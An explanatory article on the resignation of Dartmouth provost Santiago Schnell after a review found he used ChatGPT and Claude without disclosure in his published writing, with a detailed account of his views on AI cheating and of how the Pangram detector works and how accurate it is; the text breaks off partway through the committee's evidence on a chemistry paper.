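# Santiago Schnell's warnings about AI cheating and the reaction to his resignation as Dartmouth provost

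## Who is Santiago Schnell, and what happened between August and October 2026?

Santiago Schnell is a Venezuelan-born mathematical biologist who was provost of Dartmouth, an Ivy League institution in New Hampshire, from July 2025 until October 2026. The provost is the university's chief academic officer, second to the president. On 9 August 2026 the Washington Post published his opinion column "Universities are fighting AI cheating. But there's a deeper problem", which argued that a degree should separate what students can do alone from what they can do with AI. On 27 October a five-member committee concluded in Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) that he had used AI to alter his published writing and had failed to disclose it in at least two cases, including the column. The next day Dartmouth's president, Sian Leah Beilock, announced Schnell's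 resignation in a public letter, *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026). Schnell had earlier defended the column as the product of his own thinking, saying he had used ChatGPT only to refine a few arguments and check the grammar.

### Schnell's career and the office of provost

Schnell grew up in Caracas, studied biology at the Universidad Simón Bolívar and took a doctorate in mathematical biology at Oxford, according to the profile Dartmouth published when it named him provost. After he had held research fellowships at Oxford, Indiana University hired him in 2004 as an assistant professor of informatics, which brought him to the United States. Four years later he moved to the University of Michigan, where he became a full professor and chaired the physiology department. He says a two-year term as president of the Society for Mathematical Biology showed him that he had a gift for administration.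 In 2021 the University of Notre Dame made him dean of its College of Science, which had five departments and more than 550 faculty and staff.

His scientific reputation rests mostly on his work on enzymes, the molecules that speed up chemical reactions in living things. Biochemists and pharmacologists use the Schnell-Mendoza equation to measure how enzymes work. He also built a model of the polymerase chain reaction, the laboratory method for copying DNA, that helps researchers calculate how many cycles an experiment needs. He kept publishing as provost. The committee counted at least 30 writings since his arrival at Dartmouth, about two a month, and his CV listed seven more as forthcoming.

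At Dartmouth the provost is also the chief budget officer. Schnell oversaw the schools of medicine, engineering, business and graduate studies, and he worked with the dean of Arts and Sciences on a reorganisation that put the faculty and student affairs under one administration. His successor also oversees Dartmouth's research, according to Dartmouth's *A Q&A With Interim Provost Matthew Delmont* (2026). The provost's office also handled much of the institution's planning for AI. In *Meet the Faculty Leadership Group on AI*, Schnell (2025) introduced a new faculty group and told colleagues that it was his job to see that the work represented all of their perspectives.

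Many provosts besides Schnell also used AI. Palmer (2026), in *Dartmouth Provost's 'AI Dependency' Sparks Backlash*, cites a 2026 survey by the trade publication Inside Higher Ed in which 71% of chief academic officers said they used AI in their work, and 65% said they used it to draft messages to faculty, staff or students.

### Why AI was already a sensitive subject at Dartmouth

Dartmouth calls itself the birthplace of artificial intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence at Dartmouth* (Dobson, 2025) gives the history behind the claim. John McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics, coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 grant proposal for a workshop. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the workshop, which met on campus in the summer of 1956. By Dartmouth's account, the other organisers were Marvin Minsky of MIT, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs.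 In the 1960s, two Dartmouth professors, John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz, developed the BASIC programming language so that ordinary undergraduates could use a computer. Administrators regularly cite this record as a reason for Dartmouth to lead again.

In his report as special advisor to the provost on AI, James Dobson, a professor of English, proposed that Dartmouth become an "AI-native university". His 22 recommendations included AI training in every degree programme and a partnership with a major AI company. The report is dated 30 June 2025, the day before Schnell took office, so Schnell inherited the plan. He then carried out much of it.

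The faculty whom the plan would affect were much less keen. Dobson designed a survey with a colleague, and in May 2025 the deans of medicine, engineering, and arts and sciences sent it to about 700 professors, lecturers and researchers, of whom 292 answered. From the results Dobson divided the faculty into three groups:

| Attitude to generative AI | Share of faculty |
|---|---|
| Early adopters, already experimenting in their teaching | 10–15% |
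| Cautious but open to using it | 20–25% |
| Hesitant, and sceptical of its benefits | about 60% |

Almost 60% of respondents had made no use of generative AI in their research or creative work, and 55% had changed their assignments and exams little or not at all. These figures are rough because the business school apparently never received the survey and no more than 35% of the faculty replied in any other school. The student newspaper later described the results more favourably, reporting that about 60% of respondents thought it important for students to learn to use generative AI and "another" 20 to 25% were cautious but open. The newspaper's 60% figure may well be accurate, since the survey asked about this and a professor can doubt the technology and still want students to understand it. But combining the two figures makes it look as if most of the faculty favoured the technology, when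 most were sceptical.

Cheating was already part of the dispute at Dartmouth. Since July 2024 the college's default rule has barred students from using generative AI in coursework unless the instructor expressly permits it, but Dartmouth also gives students free access to the tools. In August 2025 its official newsletter promoted a new model on the campus chatbot as a way to "draft, edit and refine papers". The history professor Bethany Moreton wrote to administrators that many colleagues read this as encouraging students to skip the work that teaches them to think, and she called the offer an "industrial-strength inducement to cheat". Her letter appears in The Dartmouth's *Professors, companies and the College* (2025).

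Schnell told a general faculty meeting on 10 November 2025 that Dartmouth would partner with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Dartmouth (2025) announced the agreement on 3 December and described itself as the first Ivy League university to launch AI "at institutional scale". Students, faculty and staff would get a version of Claude designed for education, the careers office would use it for coaching, and Dartmouth would build its own applications on Amazon's software. The agreement was not exclusive, and Dartmouth kept ChatGPT and other models available.

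The Dartmouth reported the objections in January 2026 in *College announces AI partnership with Anthropic* (2026). Many concerned copyright. In September 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action in which authors accused it of downloading their publications without permission to train Claude. More than 130 arts and sciences faculty members, including President Beilock, had works named in the case. Katie Hornstein, an art historian with a claim in the settlement, asked whether the company's conduct mirrored the dishonesty that Dartmouth's honour code forbids, and thought the partnership sent students and faculty a mixed message.

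Other professors complained about how Dartmouth had reached the decision. Matthew Garcia, of Latin American studies, said administrators had not honoured shared governance, the principle that faculty and administration run the institution together. Mary Coffey, another art historian, had heard from members of the faculty group on AI that administrators consulted them only after the decision, and then only about the wording of the announcement. A Dartmouth spokeswoman replied that Schnell had announced the partnership at the November meeting, where several professors gave their views. Her reply partly answers a charge of secrecy, but it does not address Coffey's complaint that the faculty had no part in the choice.

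Opinion was divided. Sean Westwood, a government professor who studies and works with AI, said it would be "irresponsible" to pretend that graduates will not need it in their jobs. The English professor Aden Evens, also a claimant, thought it "deeply wrong" to hire the company that had taken his writing, but he did not oppose generative AI itself. Schnell firmly supported the partnership. He told the newspaper that AI was born at Dartmouth and could be "reborn" there for education and research.

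In February the Boston Globe reported that some professors were unnerved by the intrusion of AI and by the thought that Dartmouth might be giving in to pressure from technology companies, according to New America's *Dartmouth College Went All-In on AI. Then Came the Tension* (2026). In June the faculty group on AI issued its own report. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine reported that the group called AI a major disruption to teaching, said institutions had not responded strongly enough, and urged every instructor to set a clear policy allowing or banning it. The provost published his column two months later.

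### Language models, detectors and disclosure

A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system that produces and edits text. Its developers train it on a large amount of writing to predict, word by word, how a passage is likely to continue. The two relevant here are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A user types a request and can paste in a draft. The same program can correct a comma, reorganise an argument or write a whole essay from a one-line instruction, so saying that someone "used AI" doesn't explain what the program did. The service may also keep a log of the exchange, which can provide that information. *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the committee relied partly on such logs.

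An AI detector is software that estimates, from the finished text alone, whether a person or an LLM wrote a passage. The detector at issue is Pangram. The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as 'AI-written'* (2026) explains that the company trains a neural network on human and machine-made documents until the network can tell them apart. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Pangram labels a text as AI when it attributes more than 80% of it to a machine. The company puts its rate of false positives, human-written texts wrongly labeled as AI-written, at 0.01%, or one text in ten thousand, although Albergotti also mentions Stanford research suggesting that detectors sometimes flag people whose first language is not English. Because a detector analyzes only the wording, even a correct result cannot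 show whose ideas the words express or what the author asked the machine to do.

Disclosure means telling an editor, a journal or the reader that AI was used in a text, and how. Dobson's report on AI is a good example. Its appendix discloses that ChatGPT sorted the 85 written comments from the faculty survey into themes, names the model and describes the procedure, so that a sceptical colleague could check the work. Some publishers allow AI if the author declares it. The Washington Post is stricter, and has guest writers confirm that a submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". An author who signs that statement after using ChatGPT on the submission has therefore made a false statement as well as failing to disclose the use of AI.

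### From the column to the resignation

All of the following dates fall in 2026.

- 9 August: the Washington Post publishes Schnell's column.
- 26 August: Albergotti, writing for the news site Semafor, reports that Pangram labelled the column as entirely AI-written.
- 21 September: The Dartmouth publishes its own investigation, also using Pangram, of Schnell's articles and opinion pieces from 2026.
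- 25 September: Beilock convenes the committee to review his use of AI.
- 27 October: the committee delivers its report to her.
- 28 October: Beilock announces that Schnell has resigned as provost and is leaving the university.
- 28 October: in the same letter, she names the historian Matthew Delmont interim provost.

The student newspaper's investigation came almost four weeks after the Semafor report, and the committee followed only four days later. Two of its five members had a connection with Schnell's appointment. The chair, computer scientist David Kotz, was Schnell's immediate predecessor as provost, and Odette Harris, a Dartmouth trustee, had served on the search committee that helped choose him.

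Schnell made no public comment when his departure was announced. He referred questions to his lawyers, who did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026). Delmont, the new interim provost, is a specialist in African American history who came to Dartmouth in 2019. He will serve through June 2028 and has said his first task is to provide stability. The day after the announcement, Dartmouth opened a conference, "AI at 70: What Must Remain Human?", to mark 70 years since the 1956 workshop, and Delmont toured the student projects on display.

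## What had Schnell said about AI and cheating?

Schnell's August column started from the campaign against cheating, but its main proposal was that degrees should "distinguish what students can do independently from what they can accomplish with AI", as The Dartmouth quotes him. Palmer also describes the proposal as advice to universities about the degrees they offer. In the year before the column, Schnell had promoted AI at Dartmouth and called it useful to professors and administrators. He had also warned that a student can hand in polished prose without having learned anything.

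### The August column

The column's title gives the first two steps of its argument, that universities are fighting AI cheating and that there is a deeper problem. The Washington Post's web address for the column instead has the wording that the fight "doesn't go far enough". Both versions treat the fight as justified but insufficient, though neither is necessarily Schnell's, since newspaper editors usually write the headlines.

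Neither Palmer nor The Dartmouth explains what the deeper problem was. Schnell had drawn a similar distinction a few months earlier in *Repairing the Ruins*, an essay on AI and education in the National Catholic Register. He wrote that the deepest challenge was not academic integrity, "though that problem is real", but whether schools and universities would come to define learning as the production of acceptable outputs. If he meant the same thing in August, the deeper problem is that universities grade a finished essay and take it as proof of learning. This would fit his proposal about degrees well, but it is an inference from the earlier essay.

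One can reconstruct the case for such a proposal with an example. Suppose two students hand in equally good economics essays, one written alone and the other with ChatGPT. They get the same grade, and an employer who reads their transcripts cannot tell them apart. If the college banned AI and enforced the ban perfectly, its grades would show what each student can do alone, but not whether either can use AI well, which an employer may also want to know. If it allowed AI everywhere, its grades would measure the student and the software together. A degree that reported the two abilities separately would avoid both problems.

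Schnell's proposal would not eliminate cheating, because a student could still secretly use AI on the part of the degree that certifies unaided work. To prevent that, the college would need supervised exams or something similar. The published accounts of the column do not specify how Schnell would have handled this, or whether he wanted separate exams, separate grades or two entries on a transcript.

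In the column as reported, Schnell assumes that students will use AI and that a university should give them some credit for what they achieve with it. He does not condemn them for using it. His proposal implicitly rules out presenting assisted work as unaided, because that would make half of the degree false. The quoted sentence does not show whether he wrote more harshly about cheats elsewhere in the column.

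It is also unclear whether he wrote anything there about professors and administrators, or about disclosure. Palmer and The Dartmouth describe a proposal about students' degrees without mentioning either subject. Both were reporting on the provost's own use of AI, so a demand for openness from everyone would have been an obvious line to quote. Its absence is some evidence, though not strong, that he didn't write one.

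### Interviews and letters, May 2025 to February 2026

Schnell had no public position on AI when he was preparing to become provost, or at least he did not volunteer one. AI does not come up in his long May 2025 interview with The Dartmouth, *Q&A with incoming provost Santiago Schnell*. Asked about his priorities, he named the new School of Arts and Sciences. He also hoped to keep doing some research, because a provost who remains a working scholar can be a "role model" for everyone else at the institution, including students. He said he found research relaxing but would drop it as soon as it got in the way of serving the institution.

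Schnell did not mention cheating in his November 2025 letter introducing the faculty group on AI. He wrote that the group would help work out where AI could speed up Dartmouth's mission and where "deliberate restraint" was essential to protect its values and teaching. He also invited colleagues to tell him about work they were already doing with AI or in response to it. His description of the group's task may be more Dartmouth's than his own, since a college spokeswoman used nearly identical terms when speaking to the student newspaper two months later.

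His comments on the Anthropic partnership in January 2026 were much more promotional. He told The Dartmouth that the Amazon software included in the agreement would let the college lead change on the "ethical use of AI" through guidelines for students and faculty. This is the clearest sign before August that he thought professors should have rules on AI too, though he did not say what the guidelines would require. In the same interview he referred to the faculty survey of May 2025, in which a majority were "highly concerned" that generative AI might inhibit critical thinking, spread misinformation or undermine academic integrity. He did not respond to those concerns in any of his quoted remarks.

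Later that month he spoke to EWTN, a Catholic broadcaster. Schnell (2026), in *Santiago Schnell on EWTN News*, dated the interview to 30 January and highlighted his "moral obligation" to leave Notre Dame and protect higher education, but did not mention AI. According to *Ivy League Influencer*, a National Catholic Register profile based on the interview, he saw generative AI as a potential boon for the liberal arts because it might force universities back to more personal kinds of teaching and assessment, such as oral exams and tutorials. The benefit he expected would come largely from AI making the take-home essay unreliable.

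Schnell gave a more detailed view on 26 February in *An Interview with Provost Santiago Schnell*, in The Dartmouth Review, a conservative student paper. He drew a circle to represent everything people know. The middle is settled knowledge, and the edge is the frontier with the unknown. The edge gets longer as the circle grows, so learning more also exposes more that nobody understands. He said AI "works pretty well right here in the middle" but less well at the frontier, which he thought a university should prepare students for.

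It is unclear how strongly he made this second point, because The Dartmouth Review printed two accounts of the conversation together. In one, AI is no help at the frontier and can do harm there. In the other, it is "not yet effective", which leaves open the possibility that better software could help. In both accounts, he recommended AI but with limits. He proposed small classes in which assignments would be "interrogated" to make sure that students had the judgment to go with their work. Such questioning would also expose students who could not explain essays they had handed in, although Schnell is not reported to have presented it as a measure against cheating.

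### The essay on Milton and the spring of 2026

Schnell's essay in the National Catholic Register was his fullest statement on AI before the column. It had appeared by 3 May 2026, when a blogger linked to it in a post with the same main title, *Repairing the Ruins* (2026). The blogger approved of the essay and added that teachers should let students use any source they like, as long as they attribute it fully.

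The essay begins with the poet John Milton's 1644 tract *Of Education*. Milton held that language is only a means of conveying things worth knowing, and he criticised schools for demanding compositions and speeches from pupils who had not yet read or observed enough. Schnell thinks language models repeat this mistake on an industrial scale by supplying finished prose before the student has done the reading, questioning and revising that would give it meaning. Teachers have long accepted good prose as evidence of education, but a student can now produce it without having grappled with the question.

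He therefore distinguishes work that matters for its product from work that matters for its effect on the person doing it. Weighing conflicting evidence and judging whether a conclusion is warranted belong to the second kind. A machine may produce a sound verdict, but the student who asked for it gets no practice in judging, much as nobody gets fit by watching a machine lift weights. A student could declare every use of AI, break no rule and still learn nothing, so Schnell writes that the danger is "not only dishonesty" but also substitution.

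Schnell did not want universities to avoid AI tools. He wrote that it would be "foolish" to deny that they were useful. A professor could use them to prepare discussion questions, a researcher to survey the literature faster, and an administrator to speed up routine writing. But his warning applied to these people too. He wrote that a researcher can produce a competent summary without having seen the problem clearly, and that a professional can sound informed without having formed a judgment. He also listed taking responsibility for one's claims among the acts that nobody can delegate. He never said whether a professor's published argument counted as routine writing or as the sort of thinking a person has to do alone.

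His recommendations to institutions were fairly conventional. He rejected panic and "blanket prohibition", and asked for more in-class writing, oral defence of arguments and seminars on live questions, and for laboratory work in which students explain what a result does and does not show. He also wanted universities to reinvest in teachers who are active scholars. He thought it reasonable to expect students who used AI to disclose in some detail what they had asked, what the system had produced, what they had kept or rejected, and why.

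Schnell described this disclosure as a matter of "intellectual ownership", meaning the habit of standing behind one's own thinking, and said its purpose was not surveillance. He asked it only of students, although his reason applies equally to professors, researchers and administrators. The requirement also depends on students' honesty, because a teacher who sees only the finished essay cannot easily check a student's account of how it was written. In-class writing and oral exams do not have this weakness.

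Schnell writes that substitution is self-defeating if education is the formation of judgment. That is true for students who want to learn, but students who mainly want the credential lose nothing they care about by letting ChatGPT write their essays, provided nobody notices. Universities have rules against cheating because of such students, and an appeal to the purpose of education will do little to stop them. The August proposal addresses this problem better because it changes what the credential certifies.

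The essay both warns about AI and promotes it, and its tone is hopeful. Schnell thought universities had been rewarding polish over understanding long before the first language model, and that AI had made the habit impossible to ignore. If this pushed them to recover the point of education, he wrote, the age of AI might be one of renewal.

Two of Schnell's other public statements from these months were about Catholic universities rather than AI. *What Does Academic Freedom Look Like at a Catholic University?* (Schnell, 2026), published on 31 March, discussed a disputed appointment at Notre Dame and argued that a university that advertises a Catholic identity is making a promise to students and their families. According to the National Catholic Register's *‘You Own the Word Catholic’*, he told the American Catholic bishops on 10 June that universities had grown alike by chasing rankings and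 were training people for a first job instead of for life. His Milton essay made a similar complaint, that institutions reward the outward sign of an education over the education itself. These complaints make it less surprising that he wrote about what a degree ought to mean when he addressed cheating in August.

### Is "warned against AI cheating" accurate?

After the accusations, ABC News described Schnell's piece as a guest column on AI cheating. According to *AI for Me, but Not for Thee* (Warner, 2026), the student Eli Moyse objected that Schnell had used AI to produce an opinion piece about students who cheat with it. Both descriptions of the column's subject are fair, since the word "cheating" is in the title and Schnell had already written that the problem was real.

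It is a misleading description of his position because it makes him sound more hostile to AI than he was. He brought the Anthropic agreement to the faculty and defended it, he opposed blanket bans, and his August proposal would have given students credit for what they could do with AI. He considered cheating a lesser problem than AI's other effects on education. In his reported remarks, he did not call for harsher penalties or more use of AI detectors.

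The phrase also wrongly suggests that he was worried only about students. In the essay, he warned researchers and other professionals about fluent text with no judgment behind it, and in January he spoke of guidelines for faculty. More accurately, he promoted AI while warning people not to let it think for them. However, students are the only people he is known to have asked to disclose how they had used it.

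## How was it established that Schnell used AI without disclosing it?

Schnell acknowledged using ChatGPT on his August column in the first news story to question it, so the dispute was over how much of his published writing AI had shaped, what it had done to the text, and whether he had broken publishers' rules by not declaring it. Semafor and the student newspaper investigated with the AI detector Pangram, which labelled the column and much of his other recent writing as AI-written. Dartmouth's committee examined chat logs, emails and publishers' policies, without using a detector, and found that he had broken the rules in at least two cases, a chemistry paper and the column.

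### What Pangram measures

Many older detectors measured how predictable a text's words were, since language models tend to produce likely words. That method can wrongly flag famous historical documents as AI-written, because models trained on those documents can predict their wording. Pangram says its neural network instead classifies a text by whether the whole text resembles human or AI writing.

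The software cuts a document into segments and gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for how much AI was involved. On the scale Pangram (2026) published in May for version 3.3, segments scoring 0.25 or less count as human, those between 0.25 and 0.75 as lightly or moderately AI-assisted, and those above 0.75 as AI. The percentage for the whole document is roughly the share of its text in segments that show signs of AI. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) gives the example of a ten-page paper scoring 30%, which probably contains about three pages of machine-like text.

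Neither number is a probability. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4*, a guide to the latest version, the software calculates a segment's score by adding the probability that it is AI-generated to half the probability that it is AI-assisted. A segment with a 50% chance of being generated, a 40% chance of being assisted and a 10% chance of being human therefore scores 0.7. A result of 96% for an article means that the software classifies nearly all of the text as machine-written, not that there is a 4% chance the author is innocent.

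### The tests by Semafor and the student newspaper

Semafor used the AI detector Pangram to test 310 guest columns, a month's worth from the Washington Post, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Albergotti reported on 26 August that Pangram labelled ten of them as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI-generated. Schnell's column was one of the ten, with a score of 100%.

An opinion piece in the Journal by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller had also scored 100%, and he confirmed that he now writes everything with AI. Most of the other writers' results were not confirmed this way. Pangram had flagged a Times essay by a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, who did not answer Semafor's questions. The Post would not comment on the 17 guest articles that Pangram had identified as partly or wholly AI-written.

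Schnell replied that the thinking was his own and that ChatGPT had refined a few arguments and checked the grammar. He added that the Post had edited the piece several times. Those edits do not help explain the score, because human editors replace some of a draft's wording with their own, which should make the text look less machine-written.

Alex Klee and Isabela Pierry of The Dartmouth then ran nine of his pieces from 2026 through Pangram, including the column and two mathematics papers. The Dartmouth reported a median "AI-written" share of 96%, which means at least five of the nine scored 96% or more, but the other four could have scored much lower. Palmer later wrote that Pangram had found Schnell's work to be 96% AI-written "across the nine professional articles", which makes the figure sound like a share of all the text combined.

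The reporters also tested what he had published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Pangram rated that writing as human-written, according to ABC News. This comparison is the most useful part of the investigation because if the software mistook his usual style for a machine's, it should have flagged his earlier work too.

An email from Schnell to the newspaper provided a small test of the detector. In it, he said he used AI for "language refinement, copyediting, improving clarity and organization" and to write more efficiently. The reporters ran the email through the detector, which labelled it AI-written. Schnell then told them that he had "developed the substance and wrote a draft" before using an AI tool to help with its language and clarity. If his account is accurate, the detector correctly identified the use of AI, but the label "AI-written" was misleading because he had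 written the first draft himself.

### How often is Pangram wrong?

The student newspaper called Pangram a "near-zero error" detector in its headline, based on an audit at the University of Chicago. For that audit, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews of products and restaurants. They had four language models each write a counterpart to every passage, matching its content and length, and then ran both the human and AI passages through four detectors.

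Users can choose a detector's cut-off, and a lower one catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human writing. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged no human passages at a cut-off of 0.5 or higher, and about two at the very loose cut-off of 0.1. At 0.5, it missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on which model had written them. An open-source detector in the same test wrongly flagged at least 90% of the human passages at ordinary cut-offs, so Pangram's good result is little evidence that detectors in general are accurate.

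The audit did not include academic papers, and it used an earlier version of Pangram than the one available in August 2026. Later tests fill some of this gap. The research organisation Epoch AI tested version 3.3.2 on 495 passages that 99 well-known authors had published before 2022, a third of them scientific writing, and found no false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested the newer Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period that it treated as free of AI text, and the detector flagged two of them.

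These error rates allow a rough check on Semafor's result. Suppose that people wrote all 310 guest columns without AI. Multiplying 310 by the false positive rate gives the number of columns that Pangram should have flagged by mistake:

| Source of the error rate | Human texts wrongly flagged | False positive rate | Expected mistakes in 310 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's spokesperson, to Semafor | not given | 0.01% | 0.03 |
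| Jabarian and Imas, cut-off of 0.5 or more | 0 of 1,992 | 0% | 0 |
| Jabarian and Imas, cut-off of 0.1 | about 2 of 1,992 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | 0% | 0 |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 2 of 20,100 | 0.01% | 0.03 |

Pangram labelled ten of the 310 columns as AI. It made no errors in a test on 1,992 human passages, but its true error rate could still be above zero. A detector with an error rate of 0.15% would pass that test without a mistake about one time in twenty. But that rate would produce only about half a mistake, on average, in 310 columns. For all ten labels to be wrong, the rate would have to be about 3.2%, more than twenty times higher.

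Semafor may have used an older version of Pangram with a higher error rate than the spokesperson gave. Pangram 4 was new that summer, and the company kept version 3 available until the end of September, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). The company says Pangram 4 has a false positive rate of 0.0041%, 14 times lower than its predecessor's. That implies about 0.06% for the predecessor, or 0.2 expected false positives in Semafor's sample, which would still not change the conclusion.

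The chance that a flagged column is a mistake also depends on how common AI writing is. If only 1% of guest columns were AI-written, Semafor's sample would contain about three. A flagged column would then be AI-written about 99% of the time at the company's error rate, and about 87% of the time at the more pessimistic rate of 0.15%. The true share of AI writing is probably higher than 1%. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) estimated that 9% of new articles in American newspapers in the summer of 2025 were at least partly AI-generated. However, they used Pangram to make the estimate, and some of them work for the company, so it is not independent support for the detector.

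Pangram's result is less certain for the 40 columns it called partly AI-generated. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), a study of university applications, tested Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT. It found very few false positives when counting only the label "AI", but a much higher rate when also counting "mixed". Pangram labeled Schnell's column "AI", the more reliable of the two.

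A detector with a low average error rate could still repeatedly flag someone who writes without AI but whose style resembles a machine's. Nine flagged articles by one author are therefore weaker evidence than flagged articles by nine different authors. The results for Schnell's older writing make such repeated errors unlikely in his case.

### Are detectors biased against non-native English writers?

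Schnell raised a specific version of this objection, telling Semafor there was evidence that detectors "are biased against non-native English speakers, such as myself". The best-known evidence is from 2023, when Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran essays written for an English exam for non-native speakers through seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and 97.8% were flagged by at least one detector, according to figures reproduced by the website GradPilot.

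The cause was probably the older method of measuring predictability. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) explains that non-native writers often use more common words and vary their sentences less. Both habits are also associated with AI text, so a detector that measures predictability will mistake a careful second-language writer's prose for a chatbot's.

Pangram does not use that method. By the company's own figures, it had no false positives on the Stanford essays and a false positive rate of 0.02% on a separate collection of longer second-language texts, compared with 1.4% for the rival detector Turnitin. The company advertised version 3.3 as having fewer false positives on non-native English, so earlier versions must have made some. Even so, the Stanford result comes from a generation of detectors that neither Semafor nor the student newspaper used.

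Schnell's own record is better evidence on this point than any average, because he was already a non-native speaker when he wrote the older work that Pangram rated as human. The comparison is imperfect, since co-authors may have written parts of his earlier papers, but it is hard to see why a bias against his English would appear only after ChatGPT did. He also said he had used ChatGPT in the same reply that raised the objection, so bias could at most have led Pangram to overestimate the amount of AI in the column.

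### Can a score separate editing from ghostwriting?

Schnell also disputed what the score meant, telling the student newspaper that the "characterization" of his Post essay as "100% AI-written" was inaccurate. He said language models were "assistive tools" that did not identify the problem, design the research or "substitute for my research, intellectual judgment or authorship".

An AI detector analyzes only the words of a text, so it can't show whether the argument was the writer's own. One professor might draft a 900-word column with her own argument and examples, then ask ChatGPT to improve every paragraph. Another might type a one-line request and send the resulting 900-word column to a newspaper. Both published columns could score 100% because ChatGPT chose most of the words in each, although most people would say that only the first professor was the author of hers.

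Experiments show that this happens with much lighter editing too. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram on summaries of academic papers from 2013 to 2015, years before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of the originals, but it flagged 64% after an LLM had lightly edited them. For papers from 2023 to 2025 the figure was 80%, though some of their authors may already have used AI, since Pangram flagged 14.9% of those summaries before any editing. The study counted every score above 0.5 as a flag, which on the scale for version 3.3 includes text that Pangram would call moderately AI-assisted. The results therefore overstate how often Pangram would give lightly edited text the full "AI" label.

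Pangram's makers say that Pangram 4 can tell lightly polished text from fully generated text. According to the company's guide, asking ChatGPT to smooth out one's own paragraphs typically produces an AI-assisted result, while a very high percentage usually means that the writer pasted in a chatbot's output with some editing. If the company is right, a score of 100% is some evidence that ChatGPT did more to the column than refine a few arguments and correct the grammar. Schnell could still have written a complete draft first, because a thorough rewrite could leave none of his original wording.

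Jabarian and Imas also noted that an institution may want to allow AI grammar correction but will find it hard to separate from other uses, and that future detectors would need to identify the stage of writing at which someone used AI. Their own test could not measure this, because every passage in it was written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. The newspaper's phrase "near-zero error" is accurate for telling those two kinds of passage apart, but it does not apply to determining who wrote Schnell's first drafts.

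Another limitation is that nobody can check how a detector reached its result. A detector gives only a label and a score, as the paper on autistic writing points out, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the original passage for comparison with the suspect one. The ChatGPT conversation about the column could resolve the matter by showing what Schnell pasted in and what he got back. The committee asked for records of this kind.

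### The committee and its method

President Beilock asked the committee for answers by 21 October, less than four weeks after she convened it. Besides David Kotz, its chair, and the trustee Odette Harris, who is also a professor of medicine at Stanford, it consisted of three Dartmouth professors. Hany Farid is a computer scientist, Peter Orner directs the creative writing programme, and Lindsay Whaley chairs the linguistics department. Beilock gave them four questions about what Schnell had published since July 2025:

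- Did he meet the publishers' requirements on using and disclosing AI?
- How did he use AI in his academic and public writing?
- Was he honest about it?
- Would his use of AI violate Dartmouth policy?

The committee stated in Dartmouth's report that it did not use Pangram or any other AI tool to decide whether, or how much, Schnell had used AI, and that it wrote the report without AI. Its findings draw on evidence from logs and emails, so they do not depend on Pangram's accuracy.

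The committee judged that it did not have time to review all of Schnell's 30 or more recent publications, so it considered only those of which he was the sole or lead author. It then concentrated on pieces that met three conditions: the publisher barred AI or required its disclosure when Schnell submitted the piece; the committee had evidence that he had used AI, either from his own communications or from the logs of his Dartmouth Claude account; and the published piece had no disclosure, or an incomplete one.

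A piece that met all three conditions very likely broke a rule, because the conditions nearly define a violation. This was a sensible way to find clear cases quickly, but it means nobody can turn the two violations into a rate, such as two in thirty. The committee did not clear the other writings. Some may have involved no AI, some may have appeared where no rule applied, and in others he may have used AI in ways that left no record at Dartmouth.

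The committee also complained of "insufficient cooperation" from Schnell. He handed over his Dartmouth laptop but not the logs the committee requested from the personal LLM accounts he used for his academic and public writing. He was not available to meet when the committee asked and did not suggest another time, so it never questioned him in person about his recent work.

His lawyer questioned the fairness of the process, according to IBTimes UK's *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns After Investigation* (2026). The committee worked quickly, and it acknowledged that information Schnell had might have changed or added to its factual findings. The missing logs could have helped him, for example by showing a full draft in his own words, but they could equally have shown that ChatGPT produced the text from brief instructions. Schnell was the one who could have supplied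 them, so their absence is a weak basis for saying that the committee overlooked evidence in his favour, though it doesn't prove what they contain.

### The ChemSystemsChem paper

The committee's most detailed evidence concerns *Reaction Acceleration: Reviving the second derivative in chemical kinetics*, a paper Schnell wrote alone about how quickly a chemical reaction speeds up or slows down. The journal ChemSystemsChem published it on 16 September 2026, three weeks after Semafor's story about his column.

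The journal's reviewers had asked for major revisions. The committee read the logs of Schnell's Dartmouth Claude account and concluded that he had used Claude to edit the manuscript substantially, fix errors in computer code and generate figures. It quoted several of his requests to Claude as examples.

In one prompt, he told Claude to imagine it was an expert reviewer and asked what its report on the paper would be. In another, he asked whether it could find any scientific problem or contradiction that should stop him from submitting. A researcher might ask a colleague for the same kind of criticism, and the author still has to decide what to do about it.

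Schnell also asked Claude to make revisions to the paper directly. He supplied the source files and wrote, "Please make the corrections to the files, and the repo", meaning the collection of code that went with the paper. He also asked for any new figures that the changes required. In another message, he said he had asked ChatGPT to write a version of a response and wanted Claude to compare it with Claude's own version.

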